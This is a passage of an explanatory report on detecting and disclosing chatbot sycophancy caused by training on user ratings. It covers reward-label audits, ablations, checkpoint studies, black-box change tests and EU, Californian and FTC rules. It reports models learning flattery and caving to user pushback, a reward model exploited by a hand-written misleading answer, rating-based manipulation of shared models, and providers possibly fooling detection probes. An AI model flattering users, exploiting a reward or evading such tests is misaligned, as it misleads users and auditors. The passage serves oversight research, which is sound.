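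The researchers also found that different ways of prompting for a persona brought out different aspects of it. A vector made from responses that praise the user lavishly could easily miss a chatbot that quietly goes along with a user's mistake. A company would do better to use several vectors and to check low-scoring responses as well as high-scoring ones.

### Tracing a reward back to its labels

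When a reward model already favours the wrong answers, influence functions can help find the labels responsible. They estimate how the model's error on a few trusted examples would change if one training label counted slightly more:

influence of label d = −∇L(trusted)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d).

Here ∇ℓ(d) is the slope of the loss for that label, ∇L(trusted) is the slope of the loss on the trusted examples, and H is the curvature of the training loss. A positive result means the label makes the reward model worse on the trusted examples.

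In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), Min, Lee and colleagues tested this on 15,000 judgements from Anthropic's public dataset. In one test they reversed about 7% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another about 4% to favour more sycophantic ones. Given a randomly chosen reversed label and a randomly chosen untouched one, the method ranked the reversed label as more harmful 80% of the time in the length test and 71% in the sycophancy test. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the other scoring methods they tried reached about 60%.

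Min and colleagues then ran the method on the original labels, looking for a bias towards length. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 labels it ranked most harmful to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random 100. The method can therefore help find wrong labels in real datasets, but a company that deleted everything it flagged would also lose many good ones.

The trusted examples determine what the method can find. As few as 50 were enough, but when they came from a different dataset, the success rate fell to 62%. A company looking for flattery in relationship advice would need trusted examples from such conversations, and someone would have to decide which answers were right. The formula also assumes a simpler loss than a neural network's, and the approximations that make it practical to compute may become less accurate in larger models.

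### Changing one thing in an answer

A company can examine a reward model more directly by editing an answer and scoring it again. It could, for example, add a sentence calling the plan inspired to the chatbot's reply about the bakery, and leave the warning about rent unchanged. If the score rises across hundreds of such pairs, the reward model is rewarding the praise itself, not just the kinds of answers that tend to contain it. OpenAI didn't describe such a test of its goblin reward.

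The size of the change matters as well as its direction. Suppose praise adds 0.2 points to an answer's score on average. In the ideal RLHF solution with β = 0.5, this multiplies the odds of a praising answer over an otherwise identical one by e^0.4, or about 1.5. If 10% of answers contained such praise before, about 14% would afterwards. A company should also look at the largest increases, because strong training can push the model toward a few answers with very high scores.

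It is hard to change one feature of an answer without changing another. Adding a sentence of praise, for example, also makes the answer longer, so the test needs a third version with a neutral sentence of equal length. Praise may raise the score when the user shares a business plan but not when the user asks for code.

Sparse autoencoders can suggest which edits to try. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes finding the features that most raised or lowered the score of a preference model with seven billion weights. It also describes using those features to write a misleading, high-scoring answer by hand.

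*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) goes further and builds the reward model from such features, so that anyone can read the weight of each. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "Guidance and support", but the text that activates it includes the sign-off "Take care!" and an offer to help with something else. Someone who read only the label would approve of the feature and might miss that it rewards the same kind of polite farewell that spread in Meta AI.

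### Finding out what caused a change

The methods described so far find suspicious data or rewards. To learn how much a signal changes the model, a company has to train with and without it. Han and colleagues at Meta did this when they varied only the weight of predicted hearts. This kind of comparison, called an ablation, works equally well for a data source, such as conversations from one product. The company should repeat each run with different random seeds, because two runs with the same settings can differ.

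The measured effect of a change depends on what else is in the training. In the earlier example of OpenAI's update, the original reward made 12% of answers flattering, one added change raised this to 23%, two to 40% and three to 60%. Adding one change to the original model raises the share by 11 points, while removing the same change from the final model lowers it by 20, and both figures are correct. With three changes, the company could train all eight combinations to see how they interact, though few companies would do that with a full-sized model.

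An ablation of one update, like an ordinary A/B test, misses effects that build up over many updates. To measure them, the company can keep a small, random group of users on a model that has never learned from user reactions, and compare them with everyone else after six months or a year. The control model still needs other improvements, such as new facts and safety fixes, or the differences between the groups will mostly come from its being out of date.

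A company can also test whether its model is getting better in general or only adapting to the people it learns from. To do this, it excludes a random group of users' conversations from training but gives those users the same model as everyone else. If the model improves for the other users but not for this group, it has adapted to particular people. In a product with millions of users, the difference would probably be small unless some people supply a great deal of the data.

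A company needs large groups to detect changes in rare harms. Anthropic found severe distortion of reality in 0.076% of Claude conversations. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, a company would need about 244,000 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.1%, and more if the same people appeared repeatedly. A group of a few thousand users could reveal a change in tone but would probably miss this rise.

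A fixed set of prompts helps separate changes in the model from changes in its users. Suppose the rate of flattery rises from 10% to 14% in live traffic, but only from 10% to 11% on the fixed prompts. Most of the increase then seems to come from changes in what users send the chatbot. But the chatbot may have encouraged those changes, and only the randomised comparison with users outside the loop can show whether it did. The company must also keep the fixed prompts and close copies of them out of training, and add a new set from time to time because people's requests change.

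Approval shouldn't be the main outcome in these trials, since training may have targeted it. A company could ask people three months later whether the advice worked, have experts check a random sample of answers, or count how often users return to report a mistake. It should try to reach everyone it assigned to each version, including those who stopped using the product, since they may be its sharpest critics.

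### What the checkpoints show about sycophancy

A company that saves a copy of its model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training can see where a behaviour first appears. Two studies from October 2026 compared checkpoints of open models to trace sycophancy, and their results complicate the common view that preference training is its source.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions, with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". It measured the gap, which is how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one in log-probability, and the push, which is how much of that lead the suggestion removes. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

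Counting switched answers can therefore be misleading. Suppose a base model, which has had only pretraining, has a lead of 1 and the suggestion pushes it by 1.5, so it switches. After further training, the lead is 4 and the push is 2, so it keeps its answer. The further-trained model looks less sycophantic even though the suggestion moved it more. Yao and colleagues found that training after pretraining typically made the lead two to twenty times as large.

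Every base model already gave some sources more weight than others, such as a professor over an unreliable stranger. Later training mostly preserved this ranking. In ten chosen comparisons across models and datasets, the base model and the released model trained from it agreed in 196 of 200 cases, so deferring to a claim in the prompt seems to come largely from pretraining.

By contrast, models began giving way more often in conversation after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that the researchers could test mostly kept their correct answers. Every later checkpoint gave them up more often than its base model did. In the Tülu 3 family, the fine-tuned checkpoint gave way most and preference training reduced the problem, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

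Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied many more models, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of training. They showed each model a short moral story, wrote its first verdict for it, and had a user disagree. They then measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict than it did after a neutral remark. In OLMo-3, this gap jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points during pretraining, within 2,000 steps of the introduction of instruction-style data. In Apertus, another open model, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 10 to 27 points. Across 29 lines, later training typically changed the gap by about 11 points, upwards in some and downwards in others.

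The studies disagree about whether base models give way in conversation, probably partly because they tested different situations. In Huang and Cai's main measure, the model was defending an answer it hadn't chosen against an opinion that named the opposite verdict. In Yao and colleagues' test, the user objected to the model's own correct answer without naming another. When the user did name one, Llama 3.1, one of the base models, switched about half the time. The two teams also used different questions and models, so the type of objection and who chose the answer may not fully explain the disagreement.

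Huang and Cai found that two models can give way to users' disagreement equally often but on different questions, and that which questions those are depends mostly on each model's own later training. Hermes 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model. On a story about a person who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, the user's disagreement raised Hermes's rate of abandoning its verdict from 12% to 94%, but raised Llama's only from 49% to 60%.

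For one large Tülu 3 model, 90% of the questions in the fifth where the checkpoint after preference training was most sensitive to pressure were also in the released model's most sensitive fifth. The overlap was only 50% when the questions were chosen with a different model built on the same base, and would be 20% if they were chosen at random. A company that has time to examine only a few hundred conversations closely should therefore choose them with its own previous checkpoint, not with published results for a related model.

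These results show that a company can't attribute all of a released model's sycophancy to user ratings, though ratings may still contribute. It has to subtract the sycophancy that was there before ratings entered training, and it has to look at individual questions, because the average can stay the same despite large changes in both directions. It also can't assume that user approval enters only at preference training. If it chooses its supervised fine-tuning examples by thumbs-up, approval can enter at that earlier stage.

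Neither study varied the feedback itself. Data, methods and length of training all changed between checkpoints, so the studies show when sycophancy changed but not what caused the change. The models also answered with a single letter or verdict, which is very different from giving months of advice about a marriage. A company can best use checkpoints to narrow down the possible causes, then test the suspected one with matched training runs.

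### Cost, privacy and the temptation to train on the audit

Most of these checks take little computation compared with training a large model. Feedback Forensics and similar tools need some calls to a language model, and persona vectors need about a hundred responses per trait. Min and colleagues took 11 hours to prepare 100,000 labels for influence functions and then 92 seconds to compute the scores. Compression reduced the storage from as much as 16 terabytes to about 26 gigabytes. If the time grows in proportion to the number of labels, ten million would take about 46 days on the same hardware, so a large company would have to use more machines or sample its labels.

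Matched training runs cost far more, because each one repeats part of the training. A company can save money by repeating only the stage where the signal enters, or by using a smaller model. A smaller model may react differently, so it is better for finding problems than for ruling them out. Keeping some users outside the loop has a different drawback, since some of them will spend months with a model that the company believes is worse.

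Privacy limits how much a company can keep. A lineage record links a training example to a conversation, and sometimes to a person. That link lets the company remove a deleted conversation from future training sets, but it also makes a leak more harmful. Comparing selected conversations with the rest is even harder, because it requires information about conversations the company didn't select and may soon have to delete.

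One compromise is to measure each conversation during selection, keep only totals by topic, language and model version, and delete the text. The totals need a minimum group size, or they may identify someone, such as the only person who discussed a rare disease in Welsh. The drawback is that the company can't measure anything else about those conversations after deleting the text. For example, if it saved only emoji counts and reply lengths, it couldn't later find out when its model started mentioning goblins.

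The greatest risk to a working audit is that the company will train on its measure, which is an obvious thing to do once the measure finds flattery reliably. Suppose 10 answers in 100 are flattering and a detector catches eight of them. The company removes those eight, leaving two flattering answers among 92 that the detector can't find. If users favour this undetected kind at the earlier ratio of 1.2, it grows from 2% to 12% of answers in ten rounds. That is more than the original 10%, but the detector still reads zero.

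Even using an audit only to choose between finished models weakens it. If ten candidates all flatter in 10% of answers and the typical measurement error is one percentage point, the candidate with the lowest reading will show about 8.5% on average, purely by luck. A company that releases that model and reports that figure will claim an improvement that never happened. Retesting the chosen model on fresh prompts removes this error, as long as the company doesn't switch to another candidate when it dislikes the result.

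## What outsiders can detect and what the law makes companies disclose

People outside a company can examine only the answers its chatbot gives. By collecting enough answers, sometimes for less than a dollar, they can show that a model has changed. Finding out why it changed is much harder, and the laws on training data don't require companies to publish most of the facts that would help.

### Comparing a chatbot with its earlier self

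Asking a chatbot the same question twice proves little, because its answers are partly random. To detect a change, a tester has to send the same prompts many times on two dates and compare the answers. Suppose she asks about a doubtful bakery plan 100 times in March and 100 times in June, and the number of flattering answers rises from 10 to 18. If nothing had changed, a difference that large would turn up about one time in ten. If she asks 500 times in each month and gets 50 and 90 flattering answers, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance is below one in a thousand.

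That count can detect only a change in flattery. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole answers instead. For each prompt, they count the positions at which two answers contain the same token, then calculate

distance = average match within sample 1 + average match within sample 2 − 2 × average match between the samples.

If two answers from the same month match on average at 20 of 50 positions, and a March answer and a June answer match on average at 15, the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 10. For an unchanged model, it would be close to zero. To judge whether 10 is large, the tester can randomly reassign the answers to the two months many times and count how often the distance is at least 10.

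Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as storing the weights less precisely to save money. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those produced by the weights Meta had released. For a closed model such as ChatGPT, outsiders have no released weights to compare with, so they can detect a change this way only if they saved answers from before it.

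### An early study and its critics

The choice of test questions matters as much as the statistics. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much more accurate. Chen and colleagues attributed part of GPT-4's drop to the June version being less likely to follow requests to reason step by step.

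Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the study's first version had tested models only on prime numbers. A model that switched its usual guess from "prime" to "composite" would then seem to have lost an ability it never had. They also pointed out that the study had marked correct code as failing when the model put formatting marks around it. GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but these tests were weak evidence that it had become less capable.

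The study also compared versions that OpenAI had publicly labelled as different, so it didn't uncover a hidden change. *ChatLog* (2023) describes closer monitoring, with monthly and daily records of ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks.

### Cheaper alarms

Benchmarks are expensive to repeat every hour, so newer methods use very short prompts. One method uses the log probabilities that some services return for the most likely next tokens along with the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send only the letter "x", request one token, and compare the average log probabilities from two periods. In tests on open models, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues.

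Researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each one model offered by one provider, for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. They contacted four of the providers about suspected changes. Two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

None of the 37 changes involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but ChatGPT may still have changed. Providers typically offer developers endpoints with fixed versions, while OpenAI can update the model in its chat app without changing the name, as it did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

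*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes in a model using only the words of its answers, because only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. When randomness is set to its minimum, a model nearly always starts its answer to a given prompt with the same token. But for some prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A slight change in the weights usually breaks the tie.

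If each of the tied tokens appears half the time, an unchanged model has a one in four chance of giving the same token three times in a row on one such prompt, and about a one in a thousand chance of doing so on all of five such prompts. Fifteen one-word answers can therefore be good evidence of a change. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

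Outsiders can use these methods more easily on developer endpoints than on consumer apps, where people click thumbs-up and a feedback loop is most likely. An app adds its own instructions and perhaps notes from memory, and it usually doesn't let the user control the randomness of its responses.

### Why a change doesn't reveal its cause

A test this sensitive also detects many changes that training didn't cause. In 2025, the system prompt of Grok on X was changed improperly three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. The same year, infrastructure faults at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. None of these changes came from retraining a model on user reactions.

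A change in sampling settings can also look like a change in a model's character. Suppose a model begins each answer with either praise or criticism, and 10% begin with praise. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 1 to 1.5 increases that share to 19%. The increase is about as large as in the bakery test, although the model's weights are the same.

Even when the weights have changed, the company may have changed them for a reason unrelated to the behaviour the tester noticed. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code and could detect the difference in how it continued Wikipedia passages. A company that added programming exercises to its training could likewise alter the tone of its chatbot's relationship advice without using any conversations about relationships.

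A tester watching ChatGPT in late April 2025 could have detected three separate changes: the update that made the model more flattering, the new system prompt and the return to the earlier model. Only the update included the new reward based on users' ratings. A change in routing can also come from user reactions, even if no language model's weights change, because OpenAI trains GPT-5's router partly on user preferences.

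### What evidence would identify a loop

Outsiders can get some evidence about why a company's models changed by testing for the traits that user reactions should favour. If flattery increased over eight releases while unrelated habits stayed level, it would be more plausible that the models had learned from users. But a company that deliberately chose a warmer tone could produce the same pattern.

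Microsoft's older Copilot app does not use conversations from South Korea and Vietnam for training, which creates a natural experiment. If user reactions had made the app's answers warmer, the effect might be weaker in Korean and Vietnamese than in other languages. This comparison would work only if the effect stayed largely within each language. There is reason to doubt that, because ChatGPT's mentions of goblins spread beyond its Nerdy personality.

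A more direct test would use the method of Hillel and colleagues, who changed a model's answers for all users by submitting a few hundred ratings. A group of users could approve answers containing a harmless invented word, then check whether the next release used it without prompting. Success would show that ratings affect the model's weights, but not how much ordinary ratings matter. The testers would also be tampering with a product that other people use.

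To confirm a loop, an investigator would need to know which conversations and ratings went into each release, and to compare the release with a matched training run that left them out. She would also need evidence that the changed model altered later conversations or ratings, and that the company trained on those too. The company holds nearly all of this evidence, so outsiders depend on what it publishes or what the law makes it disclose.

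### What the laws cover

| Measure | Who it covers | What it requires | Selection rules and reward weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market | A public summary of training content | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(4) | High-risk AI systems that continue to learn in use | Measures against harmful feedback loops | No public disclosure |
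| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Public documentation of training datasets | Types of label and the purpose of data processing, but no reward weights |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry, 2025 | Seven companies with consumer chatbots | Answers to the FTC | Not among the announced topics |

The EU summary must follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. Under the heading "User data", a provider must state whether it trained on users' interactions with the AI model and whether it used data from its other products. If so, it describes those products and the kinds of data, such as text or images. It must also state whether the model keeps training on new data after the latest collection date.

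A company that trained a model the way Meta trained its characters would have to split its description of the training across several parts of the form. Users' prompts count as user data, answers from a larger model as synthetic data, and comparisons by paid annotators as "other sources". A reader could learn that the company used all three but not how it combined them.

To protect trade secrets, the Commission left the exact mix of sources and the details of how providers curate data and train models out of the form. The form's questions about removing illegal content also exclude data selection practices. A company that gives thumbs-up clicks almost no weight can therefore fill in the user-data section the same way as a company that uses them as its main reward.

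The reported size of the training data would also reveal little about the role of user conversations. Maynard, who keeps a dataset of published summaries, found that six of 11 models were in the top band, above 10 trillion text tokens. A hundred million conversations of 1,000 tokens each would be at most 1% of such a total, but they could supply every label for the reward model.

Providers must update a summary every six months if further training requires it, or sooner if the new data make a significant difference. A model updated every five hours, as Cursor's Composer is, could go through almost 900 updates in six months.

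Article 15(4) of the AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. For example, a program might rank job applicants and learn from recruiters' choices. If recruiters mostly interview the people it ranks highest, its later training data will contain little evidence about anyone else.

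Ordinary chatbots and coding assistants are generally not high-risk systems under the Act. It is also uncertain whether a model "continues to learn" if the company retrains it separately and releases the result as a new version. The duty doesn't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

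Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has applied to generative AI systems released in 2022 or later, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence uses. Developers must publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including where the data came from, whether they include personal information, when they were collected and whether collection continues. Developers must also describe the types of labels and the purpose of any cleaning or processing.

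On a plain reading, a developer that trained on thumbs-up clicks should therefore disclose this type of label. The EU form doesn't specifically require that disclosure. Developers must also publish documentation when retraining or fine-tuning materially changes how a system works. But a high-level summary can mention "user feedback" without specifying whether users clicked a button, rewrote a question or returned to the app the next day.

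### What the published summaries contain

For months after the EU duty began in August 2025, the largest companies published little. OpenAI and Google briefly described their training data in documents released with GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* judged these descriptions far short of the template. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for summaries and found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from smaller organisations, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that omitted the section on user data.

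More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office could seek fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. OpenAI dated its GPT-5.5 summary 29 July and its GPT-5.2 summary 30 July. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* notes that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. A later count on the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page lists 46 models without a summary.

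Maynard reports that OpenAI and Meta both answer yes on user data, while the makers of the open models Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 answer no. According to Maynard, OpenAI specifies that this means data from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, rather than logs of interactions with the model. The distinction is confusing, because a ChatGPT conversation is an interaction with a model, and OpenAI trains on those by default. The form may add to the confusion, since it separates interactions with "the AI model" from those with the provider's "other services or products", and a company could count ChatGPT as a product. Anyone who read only the answer about interactions with the model might wrongly conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on chats.

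A "no" can also mislead, because a company that trained its model on people's chats with another company's chatbot can truthfully report using no data from its own users. Providers list public datasets of chats, such as WildChat, elsewhere on the form.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies to that model "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The summary's answers could remain accurate even if a later release gave more weight to users' ratings. Similarly, if OpenAI had published such a summary for GPT-4o, the April 2025 update might not have required any changes to it.

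### The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots

The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, can demand information that companies don't publish. In September 2025 it sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The inquiry, a study rather than an enforcement case, concerns chatbots that act as companions, particularly for children and teenagers. The companies had 45 days to reply.

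The FTC asked about practices related to the loop but did not mention the loop itself. According to a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the questions include how companies make money from engagement, process what users write, and monitor harm before and after release. The FTC also asked how they use or share personal information from conversations. If the FTC pursues the point, the answers could reveal whether a company trains its companions to keep people talking.

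The inquiry had produced no public findings by 23 June 2026, when MLex (2026) described the report as forthcoming. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said it would also inform the agency's enforcement strategy. For now, the inquiry indicates what regulators want to know but provides no evidence about how the seven companies train their models.

### How much companies should reveal, and to whom

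Privacy is a strong reason not to publish conversations, because people can be identified from what they write even without their names. But it does little to justify keeping selection rules secret, since a rule like Meta's cap on each character's share of a sample reveals nothing about any user.

Trade secrecy is a better argument for withholding details, since a reward formula that took years to develop would be useful to competitors. Still, researchers at Meta have published their sampling quotas and the weights from the heart experiment, so companies can evidently reveal some details without serious harm. The facts most useful to the public are less sensitive. A company could list the user signals that affected each release, and state whether it used conversations as prompts, as examples to imitate or as labels, without revealing the formula.

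Publishing exact rules would also help people who want to manipulate a model. If a company announced that it accepts up to 200 rated prompts per user, an attacker could work out how many accounts to open. This argument against disclosure applies much more to caps, thresholds and filters than to the list of signals used in training, because many companies already tell users that a thumbs-up may affect training.

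Companies can also manipulate known tests. A provider could recognise the prompt "x" and answer it as the old model would, while using the new model for all other prompts. Chauvin and colleagues think this would risk leaving detectable inconsistencies and, if discovered, damage the provider's reputation. They also report that OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter in September 2025. This blocks the one-token test there, though they give no evidence that OpenAI intended it to. Outside testers would still benefit from varying their prompts and keeping some of them secret.

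Confidential access for auditors would avoid many of these problems. An auditor could read the selection rules and reward weights, draw her own random sample of logs on the company's systems, and request a matched training run without user feedback. The Commission already has similar powers under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act. It can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and, in certain cases, evaluate the models with the help of independent experts.

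However, the public would have to trust an auditor's conclusions without seeing the evidence, and an auditor whom the company pays may hesitate to offend it. The findings of a single audit would also soon be out of date. The best arrangement is probably for companies to publish the list of signals for every release, and for auditors with continuing access to check the list against the training records.
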